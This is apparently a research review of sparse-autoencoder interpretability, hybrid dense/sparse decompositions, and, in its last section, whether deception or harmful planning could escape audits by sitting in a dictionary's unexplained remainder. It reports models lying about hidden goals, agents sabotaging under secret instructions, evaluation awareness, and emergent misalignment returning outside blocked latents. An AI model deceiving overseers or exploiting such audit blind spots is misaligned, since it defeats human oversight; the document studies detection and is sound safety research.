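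Circular features, such as those for the days of the week, at first looked like counterexamples to the idea that features are linear. Chris Olah wrote in a July 2024 update from Anthropic that the team's earlier definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if a model represents several together by adding their vectors, and represents a stronger feature by scaling its vector. A circle can meet both conditions if each day has its own direction and a stronger signal lies further from zero.

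GPT-2 small represents the days of the week with a multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues found that its first principal component tracks intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle. Olah distinguishes multidimensional features, which he thinks would require few changes to interpretability research, from a failure of linearity, which he thinks would reopen many basic questions. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace.

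Arithmetic is a more interesting test. Linear probes can read Llama3-8B's answer from the residual stream, so the answer may well be a linear feature even though hundreds of neurons produce it. The strong hypothesis is mainly about what a model represents, so it could be true even if the computations connecting those representations remain too large to list.

An unexplained remainder doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because it could consist of features that nobody has found yet. Olah notes that a dictionary with 13 million latents had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops there. Olah estimates that a complete dictionary would need at least 100 times as many features, most of them so rare that researchers might never find them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders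 can attribute any gap to undiscovered features.

### Why a failed search proves little

The opposite claim, that some computation has no sparse description, is even harder to establish because it covers every possible basis and set of parts, and an experiment tests only a few. Changing the scoring, the basis or the type of dictionary has revealed smaller or more accurate descriptions that earlier methods missed. Something can also look patternless and still have a short description. The digits of pi, for example, pass standard tests of randomness, but a short program can generate them. The "Pizza" algorithm for modular addition is a similar case in neural networks.

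A failed search for sparse parts in an ordinary model would be stronger evidence against a sparse description if the same method reliably found known sparse parts in a model of similar size and ability. Current models with known sparse parts are far too small for this comparison, and the sparse autoencoder did poorly even on a five-layer model.

Gao and colleagues think more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Larger weight-sparse models could help test this. If such a model learned a difficult task as well as a dense model and its circuit stayed small, the task would not require dense computation. If the circuit kept growing as the model improved, that would strengthen the case that the computation does not decompose, although a different kind of sparsity might still succeed.

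## Decompositions with an explicit dense part

A decomposition can give a signal that is present at every token its own place, instead of forcing it into sparse latents or leaving it in the error term. Hybrid decompositions do this by splitting an activation into three parts:

activation = sparse part + dense part + error

The dense part is usually a small linear map or a prediction from other activations. In several experiments, adding one made the remaining latents more useful or brought the model's output closer to its original predictions. But if the dense part is too flexible, it can reconstruct everything, including features that sparse latents would have made readable. Researchers have interpreted few of the dense parts they have built.

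### Backgrounds and sparse events

The idea comes from robust principal component analysis. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, asked when a matrix M can be split into a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S. In surveillance video, for example, each column of M could hold one frame. A few patterns describe the still background in every frame, so it belongs in L. People walking past change only some of the pixels, so they belong in S. The method minimises

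‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, with L + S = M

where ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. For an n × n matrix, setting λ = 1/√n recovers both parts exactly with high probability if the rank of L is not too high, its patterns are spread over many entries, and the nonzero entries of S are few enough and in random places. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) adds dense noise as a third part, and Aybat, Goldfarb and Ma (2013), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust and Stable Principal Component Pursuit Problems*, developed efficient methods for both versions.

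Some matrices cannot be split uniquely into a sparse part and a low-rank part. For example, a matrix whose nonzero entries all lie in one column is both sparse and low-rank. A dense latent creates a similar ambiguity. In a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, a dense latent fills most of its column, and its contribution to the activations is a rank-one matrix. Either part could represent this contribution, and which one does depends on how heavily each is penalized. The guarantee also does not extend to sparse dictionaries, which learn their directions from the data instead of using fixed coordinates.

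If L cost nothing, the best solution would be L = M and S = 0. A sparse autoencoder with a linear bottleneck beside it has the same problem:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + U V x + b

Here V compresses the activation's n coordinates into r numbers, and U maps these back to n coordinates. If r = n, the bottleneck can copy the activation, and no latent has to be active. A small r prevents this, but the bottleneck can still explain most of the variance. In GPT-2, where massive activations put 97% of the variance into one component, a bottleneck with r = 1 could explain that much without any latents. The total variance that a hybrid explains is therefore a poor measure of its sparse part.

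### A bottleneck of 24 numbers

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest that activations contain a low-rank component that the model needs but that is hard to describe sparsely. They added a bottleneck of rank r = 24 to dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They tried it with BatchTopK dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of for each token, and with Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

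The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With the same number of active latents, both kinds of dictionary also did better on sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify texts, and on targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the latents for one concept affects only that concept's classifier.

These results agree with the ablation by Sun and colleagues, in which most dense latents disappeared after their subspace was removed. Unlike the penalty on frequent latents, the bottleneck provides another way to represent the dense signals.

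Deng and colleagues then removed the component that the bottleneck had absorbed, which multiplied the model's cross-entropy loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components instead, which span nearly the same directions, multiplied the loss by only 2.8, and removing the 787 sparse latents best aligned with the component multiplied it by 2.9.

If the normal loss is 2.5 nats, a 7.5-fold increase brings it to about 19. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give 12.5, so the model must be confidently wrong, not just missing information. This resembles what happened when Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, although setting them to their averages did no harm. The absorbed component includes outlier coordinates, so removing it may have an effect similar to zeroing massive activations.

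The treatment of averages might also explain why two nearly identical sets of directions gave such different results. Principal components describe variation around the average, so removing them can leave the average in place. Removing the bottleneck's whole output could also remove part of the average. Replacing both the principal-component part and the bottleneck's output with their averages over many texts would test this explanation.

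The comparison with 787 latents mainly shows that the latents are redundant. Removing 24 directions deletes everything along them, whereas removing some latents leaves whatever the other latents write in the same directions. The result supports Deng and colleagues' conclusion that sparse dictionaries represent this component inefficiently, but it does not show that the dictionaries fail to represent it.

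Removing the component also lowered accuracy at classifying MMLU questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 latents aligned with topics hardly changed it. If the classifier depends on later layers, the general damage to the model could explain the drop. If it reads the edited activation directly, the component must contain nearly all the topic information that the classifier can use.

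In that case, the bottleneck may have absorbed too much. A sparse latent can represent a topic readably, and 24 unlabelled numbers are harder to read than a latent for legal questions. Applying the existing tests for position, word class and output entropy to these numbers would show how much of the component consists of signals present at every token.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Deng and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same number of active latents, but did not count the 24 additional numbers that the hybrid uses at every token. With 40 active latents, the hybrid uses 64 numbers to describe each activation, 60% more than the ordinary dictionary. With 320, the difference is only 7.5%.

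Counting numbers exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because a description also has to specify which latents are active. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, this takes 14 bits per active latent. If each value takes another 8 bits, an active latent takes 22 bits and a bottleneck number takes 8, so the 24 numbers use as many bits as about nine active latents. A fair control would therefore be an ordinary dictionary with between 9 and 24 more active latents, depending on whether one counts bits or numbers.

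The bottleneck has only about 110,000 weights, which is not a serious concern when the encoder and decoder of a dictionary with 16,384 latents together have 75 million.

Comparing models with equal numbers of active latents is reasonable for testing whether the sparse latents improve once another component handles the dense signals, but it is less suitable for showing that the hybrid is a better description overall. The bottleneck also frees some of the latents that dense signals used to occupy. The hybrid can use these for rare features, which may account for part of the improvement in probing.

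### Principal components and dense latents

Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed component with the top principal components and outlier coordinates. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that, apart from one pair, dense latents had little of their length in the top five principal components.

Both findings can be true. Twenty-four components cover much more than five, and many dense latents could lie mainly in the other 19. The match with principal components is also partly a result of the method. A linear bottleneck with 24 numbers, if trained alone, minimizes reconstruction error by using exactly the top 24 principal components. Training it alongside a dictionary changes the solution, but capturing the directions with the most variance still reduces error the most. The match is therefore weak evidence of where the dense latents pointed.

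A latent can be dense because of a component it barely overlaps with. Suppose a component has a typical value of 1,000, and a latent reads a direction whose cosine similarity with it is 0.05. The component contributes 50 to the latent's input. If the signals that the latent mainly represents contribute about 10, the component largely determines when the latent is active. The latent would become sparser if the bottleneck absorbed the component, even though less than 1% of the latent's squared length lies along that component. Measuring how much of each dense latent lies in the top 24 components, and which latents disappear when the bottleneck is added, would distinguish these possibilities.

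### The linear part of an MLP

A dense part can be much larger if the task prevents it from simply copying its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a full linear map to a transcoder, which has to reproduce an MLP's output from its input:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁ x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

An MLP is nonlinear, so W_skip cannot reproduce it alone, even with no limit on its rank. While a given set of k latents is active, a transcoder without W_skip is a linear map of rank at most k, whereas an MLP can act like a map of much higher rank. W_skip adds a high-rank map that stays the same for every input, so the latents only have to represent the MLP's departures from that map.

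Paulo and colleagues trained all three kinds of dictionary on Pythia 160M, which makes it the clearest comparison. With 32 active latents, replacing the MLP's output with the dictionary's raised the model's loss by 1.10% for a sparse autoencoder, 1.23% for a transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder. On an automatic interpretability test, they scored 74.6%, 85.4% and 86.4%, in the same order. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore came from using a transcoder, while the skip matrix mainly reduced the increase in loss. In Gemma 2 2B, the increase in loss fell from 1.60% for a sparse autoencoder to 0.53% for a skip transcoder, but there was no ordinary transcoder, so it is unclear how much the skip matrix contributed.

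Sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders had nearly the same distribution of activation densities, so the transcoders' linear skip matrix evidently does not absorb dense latents as Deng and colleagues' bottleneck does. This may be because many dense signals in an MLP's output depend nonlinearly on its input. Paulo and colleagues did not interpret the skip matrix, which has 5.3 million entries in Gemma 2 2B, but they suggested examining its singular vectors.

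### Dense maps that are rarely active

The linear map can also depend on the input. A sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, contains many maps and uses only a few of them on each token. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, define it as

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

Like a transcoder, a MOLT learns to reproduce an MLP's output. Each transform t has a low-rank map UₜVₜ and a gate that is on only if the input x has a large enough component along eₜ. The direction a transform writes in depends on x, whereas a transcoder latent always writes in the same direction.

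An explicit dense part might be useful for describing arithmetic. Transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku have separate latents for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. If the model represents numbers on circles, a few transformations might describe the same computation more briefly.

In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute and 32 times as many parameters. Lindsey and colleagues also measured how small changes to the input affected the output in another model, which had 18 layers. MOLTs matched the MLP's responses better than transcoders did, partly because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond in at most 50 independent directions.

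But an active transform counts as only one part in L0, although its map has a rank between 32 and 512. Ten active transforms of rank 32 pass on up to 320 numbers. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one for the 24-number bottleneck, on a larger scale. The results at equal parameter counts are more convincing because they do not depend on treating a transform as equivalent to a latent.

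The gates seem about as interpretable as transcoder latents. For example, one high-rank transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to explain what the maps do than when they are active. Some perform understandable steps in attribution graphs, but others carry many unrelated connections and have gates that respond to words such as "is".

### Information from earlier layers

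Much of what is in the residual stream at one layer was already there a few layers earlier, and separate dictionaries for each layer have to learn it again. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, therefore predict each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer and train a dictionary only on the difference:

residual = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The matrix A and the vector c come from an ordinary regression. In four layers of Pythia 1.4B, this hybrid explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary dictionaries, but it preserved the model's predictions better than they did when every dictionary received activations from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss was 2.40, close to the original 2.26.

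Replacing several layers in a single run is harder because each dictionary receives the errors of the previous ones. In this test on Gemma 2 9B, ordinary dictionaries raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, while the hybrid raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. In Pythia, the hybrid was better only with at least 160 active latents per layer.

It also improved sparse probing but did worse when Poduval and colleagues removed latents to make a Pythia classifier ignore a misleading clue, possibly because the same information can reach the classifier through the map.

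The map A is a full matrix, so it can carry sparse features as well as dense signals. This matters less than it would in a free bottleneck, because the hybrid applies the map to its own reconstruction of the earlier layer. A latent that writes the direction d in that layer contributes A d to the later layer. Everything the map carries can therefore be traced to earlier latents and constants, without extra numbers for each token.

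Information can persist across layers without being dense. *SCALAR* (2025) describes "staircase" dictionaries, which let each layer reuse the latents of earlier layers. In small language models, 55–75% of the active latents at any layer came from previous layers. Engels and colleagues had also reduced nonlinear error with linear maps from the reconstructions of earlier components. These results suggest that linear prediction removes repetition between dictionaries, which is a different task from absorbing signals that are always present.

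Changing the model can also reduce the loss added by inserting a dictionary. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a finished dictionary into a model and trained small low-rank changes to the model's weights so that its predictions matched the original model's. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss for Gemma Scope dictionaries. With seven dictionaries in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The dictionaries then describe inputs to a slightly different model, and the weight changes are another dense part that needs explaining.

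### Several numbers for one feature

Some features, such as the circle of months, need more than one coordinate. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give such a feature a small subspace instead of a single direction. Their dictionary selects a few groups of coordinates for each token and allows every coordinate in an active group to be nonzero, so the representation is sparse across groups but dense within each active one. To keep the groups small, training penalises the sum of singular values, as robust principal component analysis does for its low-rank part L.

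Ordinary dictionaries can represent these features, but sometimes only with many latents. Suppose a feature has length t and can point in any direction in a d-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary may use only k latents for it, with k smaller than d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an error of at most ε requires at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. For three dimensions and one active latent, the exponent is 2, so halving the error requires about four times as many directions. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough.

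A penalty on the sum of activations can favour extra latents even then. Reconstructing a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions takes two activations of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With a third latent in the vector's own direction, it takes a single activation of 1. The proof does not cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary dictionary responded to the names of months, and the 12 most important supplied 28% of their total activation. The grouped dictionary had 8 groups that responded to months, and two of them supplied 67% of the groups' total activation. One of those two contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. In GPT-2, grouping reduced feature absorption but made reconstruction worse.

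Grouping works well for features such as months because the groups are still active on few tokens. A group for position or output entropy would be active on nearly every token, so grouping changes the number of units to interpret more than how often they are active.

### Directions with little effect on the output

A decomposition can also separate directions by how much they influence the model's output. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how small changes at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B affect the final layer, averaging over 1,000 prompts. They called the 1,536 most influential directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet", and trained dictionaries on only the live part.

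The reconstructions recovered 89–94% of the loss without the quiet part and 99% with the exact quiet part added back. The exact live part alone, without any dictionary, recovered only 92–95%, so most of the shortfall came from the missing directions rather than the dictionary. Removing the quiet directions therefore worsens the model's predictions, even though small changes along them have little effect on average. Similarly, directions in the near-null space still influenced the model's predictions despite their small singular values.

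The benefits of the split are modest. Removing the quiet part made it easier to classify texts from a few coordinates of the activation, but this advantage mostly disappeared after sparse coding. The dictionaries did outperform earlier ones on SAEBench, mainly because of their new encoder, which applies a learned linear transformation and then uses the same directions to detect and reconstruct features. Restoring the quiet part also leaves a third of the residual stream's dimensions undescribed, so the 99% recovery is not comparable to the 97–99% that an ordinary dictionary reached on its own.

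### Context and new information

Some information, such as the topic or the speaker, changes slowly. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the usual training objective treats tokens as independent and sparsity as constant throughout a text. But real activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and up to 80% of the variance in one token's activation lay in the space spanned by the activations of the 500 tokens before it. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because 500 random vectors would span about 22% of the dimensions in a stream with 2,304.

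Their method, temporal feature analysis, uses attention over the earlier tokens to find a direction for the context. It projects the current activation onto this direction and describes what remains with sparse latents:

x = predictable part + new part + error

The predictable part can be dense, but the context limits which directions it can take. Most of the information about a completely unexpected word should therefore be in the new part.

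Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part followed the events in a story, separated user and assistant turns in conversations, and reflected the correct structure of sentences whose beginnings invite a wrong reading. Automatic tools could explain latents for the new part much as they explain those of ordinary dictionaries. The method is one of the few in which the dense part has a recognisable role, although that role is broad and does not give each coordinate a label.

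Averaging is a simpler way to focus on slow information. In a June 2026 update from Anthropic, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream at the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn in a conversation, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. With 50 latents active per input, a 500-token turn has 50 activations to inspect instead of 25,000. In one example conversation, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest latent for the whole turn concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the strongest latents for single tokens mostly concerned digits and arithmetic.

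A language model judge preferred the turn-level latents as a complete description 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with these latents, compared with 95% with token-level ones. Averaging discards the details that distinguish tokens instead of describing them separately, so turn-level latents can complement a token-level dictionary but not replace it.

### How the methods compare

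The table lists what each method handles outside ordinary sparse latents, how well researchers understand that part, and the main benefit they measured.

| Method | What it treats as dense | Interpretation of that part | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-number bottleneck | A few directions with high variance | Partial: principal components, outlier coordinates and topics | Up to 84% fewer dense latents and better probing |
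| Skip transcoder | The linear part of an MLP | None | Increase in loss of 0.73% instead of 1.23% in Pythia 160M |
| MOLT | The map inside each active transform | Gates often readable, maps only sometimes | Lower error than transcoders with 1,024 times the compute |
| ReSAE | What an earlier layer predicts | No direct interpretation, but traceable to earlier latents | About half the increase in loss across several layers of Gemma 2 9B |
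| Subspace-aware autoencoder | The coordinates within an active group | Clear for some groups, such as the ring of months | Less feature absorption, but worse reconstruction |
| Projection onto live directions | 768 directions with little average effect | None | Easier probing, mostly lost after sparse coding |
| Temporal feature analysis | What earlier tokens predict | Partial: events, sentence structure and speakers | Finds structure over time that ordinary dictionaries miss |
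| Turn-averaged autoencoder | No separate part, since it averages over tokens | Not applicable | Preferred for describing whole turns 77% of the time |

These benefits cannot be ranked, because the methods replace different parts of a model and differ in how they count the numbers they use. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of bits per token and the same training data, then test how well its parts predict the effects of changing the model's activations. It would also score the sparse part separately, so that a method could not score well just by moving more of the activation into an unexplained dense part.

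## Whether safety-relevant computation could sit in the unexplained remainder

Developers now look inside their models for signs of deception or harmful planning before they release them. If they do this with a sparse dictionary, they have to consider what the dictionary leaves out. The worry has three premises:

1. An audit based on a sparse dictionary reads only the dictionary's latents.
2. The unexplained remainder also affects what the model does.
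3. Nothing guarantees that the latents represent deception or harmful planning.

If all three are true, an audit that finds nothing suspicious does not rule out harmful computation in the remainder, though this does not imply that the remainder contains any.

### What audits read

The first premise fits some published audits better than others. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the new model, has a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, describes an automated pipeline that used latents for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness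 to flag transcripts from training. A sparse autoencoder for one layer misses whatever it fails to reconstruct in that layer and anything the model represents only in other layers.

Anthropic also uses tools that do not require sparsity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. But a text cannot reproduce a long list of exact numbers, so this method also leaves part of the activation unexplained. Training also rewards the descriptions only for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, not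 for being true.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural tests, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the tools connected an internal state to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of transcripts scored this high for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The low end of the scale matters more for the argument about the remainder, because a state that scores 1 is absent from the readouts but could still be present in the model.

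Tools that examine a model's internals also show only what it computes on the inputs auditors try. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes about 4,100 test sessions per model but acknowledges that "full coverage is impossible". The gaps include very long tasks, work with other AI agents and languages other than English. Even a perfect dictionary would not reveal a plan that the model forms only in such situations.

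### Effects of the remainder

The second premise is the best established, since even GPT-4 predicted text noticeably worse when it ran on a dictionary's reconstructions.

The remainder can also affect decisions related to safety. Anthropic researchers traced one refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku largely to error nodes, although their graph did show that the model was refusing for a different reason than they had expected. The model was being cautious in this case, but a harmful decision could also trace back largely to error nodes.

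Safety-relevant computation could sit in the unexplained remainder even if replacing the activations with their reconstruction barely changes the average loss. Suppose the replacement raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million and has no effect on the others. The average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats, which no one would notice, even if that token began a harmful action. A more informative test is to make the replacement during a particular decision and see whether the decision changes. If it stays the same, the remainder was not necessary for that decision, at least at the layers tested.

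### Probes for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested whether dictionaries preserve information about harmful intent. They trained probes on layer 20 activations from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A harder test used other datasets, new ways of disguising harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

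A linear probe on the original activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on the harder test. A probe that used a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents could fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse on the harder test. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

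These results may simply mean that harmful intent takes more than a few latents to describe. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on the complete reconstruction, so that the probe could use every latent. It did worse than the probe on the original activations, and the table shows by how much.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
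| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the original probe gets 1 in 1,000 such pairs wrong, a drop of 0.048 means the other probe gets about 1 in 20 wrong. Someone who tested only familiar kinds of prompts would have concluded that the dictionary lost almost nothing important.

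The original activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error term, so both probes could use the same misleading clues. The probe on the original activations still learned a signal that worked on new kinds of prompts. This suggests that the reconstruction weakens that signal, but a probe trained on the error term alone would measure more directly how much of the signal the error term contains.

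Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results of sparse probes, and they suspect a mixture of them. The dictionary may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, in which case a better dictionary would help. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may represent misleading clues just as well as useful ones. Either of these problems would remain even with a perfect dictionary.

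The dictionary's latents were still useful for finding a flaw in the data. One latent responded to question marks, and it separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this flaw before the comparison probably helped the linear probe too, so the results understate the dictionary's value.

Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. But they cite another study in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. That advantage came from taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and Smith and colleagues suspect that probes with attention could do the same without an SAE.

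### Detecting lies without a dictionary

Probes on original activations can detect some lies that nobody could identify from the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's final response contained a statement that the model believed to be false. They trained probes on about 153,000 of them. In most of these transcripts, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label does not depend on which model the researchers are studying.

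They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only that model's denials were lies. The researchers left out the models' written reasoning, so nothing in the text distinguished the two cases. Their strongest probe, a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens, had an AUC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe had not been trained on these models, so it probably hadn't just learned to tell them apart.

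Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same setting as an earlier study that had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals. Their result shows that the relevant information was in the activations, although the earlier probes did not find it. The improvement came partly from a larger and more varied training set. Their probes also got better at detecting sabotage by AI agents with secret instructions as the amount of training data increased. In that test, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning.

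The probes are not meant to catch statements that are true but misleading, and their scores do not explain why a model lies. Most of the training data is artificial, and researchers deliberately gave the tested models their hidden goals. Goals that develop during ordinary training might look different. The study did not compare its probes with sparse dictionaries, so it does not show that a dictionary would have missed these lies.

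### Latents behind emergent misalignment

Sparse latents can also capture what drives harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as giving incorrect financial advice, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found "persona" features that predicted this behaviour, and steering with these features could cause or suppress it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) asked in *BLOCK-EM* whether blocking such latents during training could prevent emergent misalignment.

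They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on bad financial advice, using a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 20. From the latents whose activity changed most, they kept those that passed two tests. Steering the original model with the latent had to make it misaligned, and steering the misaligned model the other way had to make it behave better. They chose 20 latents and trained the original model again with an added penalty:

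loss = training loss + λ Σ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activation of latent k, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same token. The penalty applies only when a latent rises above its original level. For latents that fall as a model becomes misaligned, the difference is reversed.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned, compared with none before training. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the dictionary achieved about the same reduction without this side effect. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from training on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Across six such datasets, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, while the model still learned the narrow task almost as well.

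Blocking 20 random latents had no effect, and choosing latents by how much they changed worked better when the researchers also tested their effects. No single latent was responsible. Misalignment dropped sharply when the researchers blocked 13 latents instead of 10, but blocking only the three additional ones had little effect. Even so, 13 latents are a very small share of the dictionary.

The protection did not last under longer training. After two passes through the data, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned again at one penalty setting, although the 20 blocked latents remained suppressed. Someone monitoring only those latents would have missed the misalignment.

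Ustaomeroglu and Qu then looked for the new source of misalignment. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so its return did not require changes to those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for each generated token, so the new signal must be present at layer 20. They searched that layer again and found other latents that could cause or suppress misalignment, though with about 60% of the influence of the original set. Blocking both sets during longer training kept misalignment consistently lower than blocking only the first.

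At least part of the new signal was therefore in the dictionary, but outside the set of latents that the researchers had blocked. Some of it could have been in the error term, because replacing the whole activation changes both the latents and the error. Replacing only the error term would separate their effects. The experiment is a severe test, since training directly penalised the blocked latents. Latents that developers monitor without training against them might remain informative for longer.

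### Missing, dense or unreadable

When an audit based on latents misses something, the remedy depends on the reason. The dictionary may have no latent for it. Harmful planning is probably rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on such text might not learn a latent for it even if the model represents it sparsely. Larger dictionaries or more relevant training data could help, although training on chat data reduced the gap for harmful intent only from 0.048 to 0.039.

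The information may instead lie in a dense subspace that other tools can read. For example, propositional probes recover who lives where from a binding subspace, and a bottleneck of 24 numbers seems to capture much of the information about a text's topic. However, a successful linear probe does not show that a concept is dense, because it can read the direction of a rare feature just as easily. None of the explained dense latents in Gemma 2 2B concerns deception or harm. More than half of the model's dense latents remain unexplained, but there is no particular reason to suspect them more than the rest of the model.

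A computation that no current tool can read would be the hardest case. But a dispersed computation can still leave a readable trace. For example, linear probes can read the result of arithmetic done by many small heuristics. Deception could work similarly, with many small steps producing a readable signal that a statement is false. The hidden-goal experiment is consistent with this. Anthropic likewise reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

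A model could also cause harm without representing the harm anywhere. For example, many small tendencies to favour one kind of answer could add up to consistently biased advice, even if the model never represents the advice as biased. A lie detector would not catch this, because the model would not be lying. Even if every tendency had an accurate label in the dictionary, the bias could go unnoticed until someone worked out the tendencies' combined effect.

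### What a clean audit can establish

Even much better tools might not prove that a model is not deceptive. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods make errors and that researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. If researchers find no circuit for deception, they cannot easily tell whether it is absent or they missed it. Nanda was responding in part to a more hopeful essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has.

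One commenter replied to Nanda that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could run only the part they understand and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contains. They would then not have to prove that the remainder is harmless. Another commenter agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts of models that they address.

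Nanda doubted that reconstructing activations from latents counts as understanding them. The exact activation values could carry information that the latents' labels don't describe, and the latents may not mean quite what researchers think. So leaving out the error term would not remove everything unexplained. He also worried about what might emerge from a long list of heuristics that each make sense alone.

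The 99.9% figure also depends on what is measured, because a dictionary can explain nearly all the variance by capturing massive activations while missing much of the rest of the activation. Running the model on only the explained part is a useful test if the model remains capable enough to do the work, but a high share of explained variance does not guarantee that it will.

An audit can be useful without proving absence. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and that their audit never raises a false alarm. If it would detect the goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

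(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If it would detect the goal only half the time, the chance is still 5.3%. But nobody knows the detection rate for goals that arise naturally. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately giving models hidden goals, as in the lie-detection study, but those goals may be easier to find.

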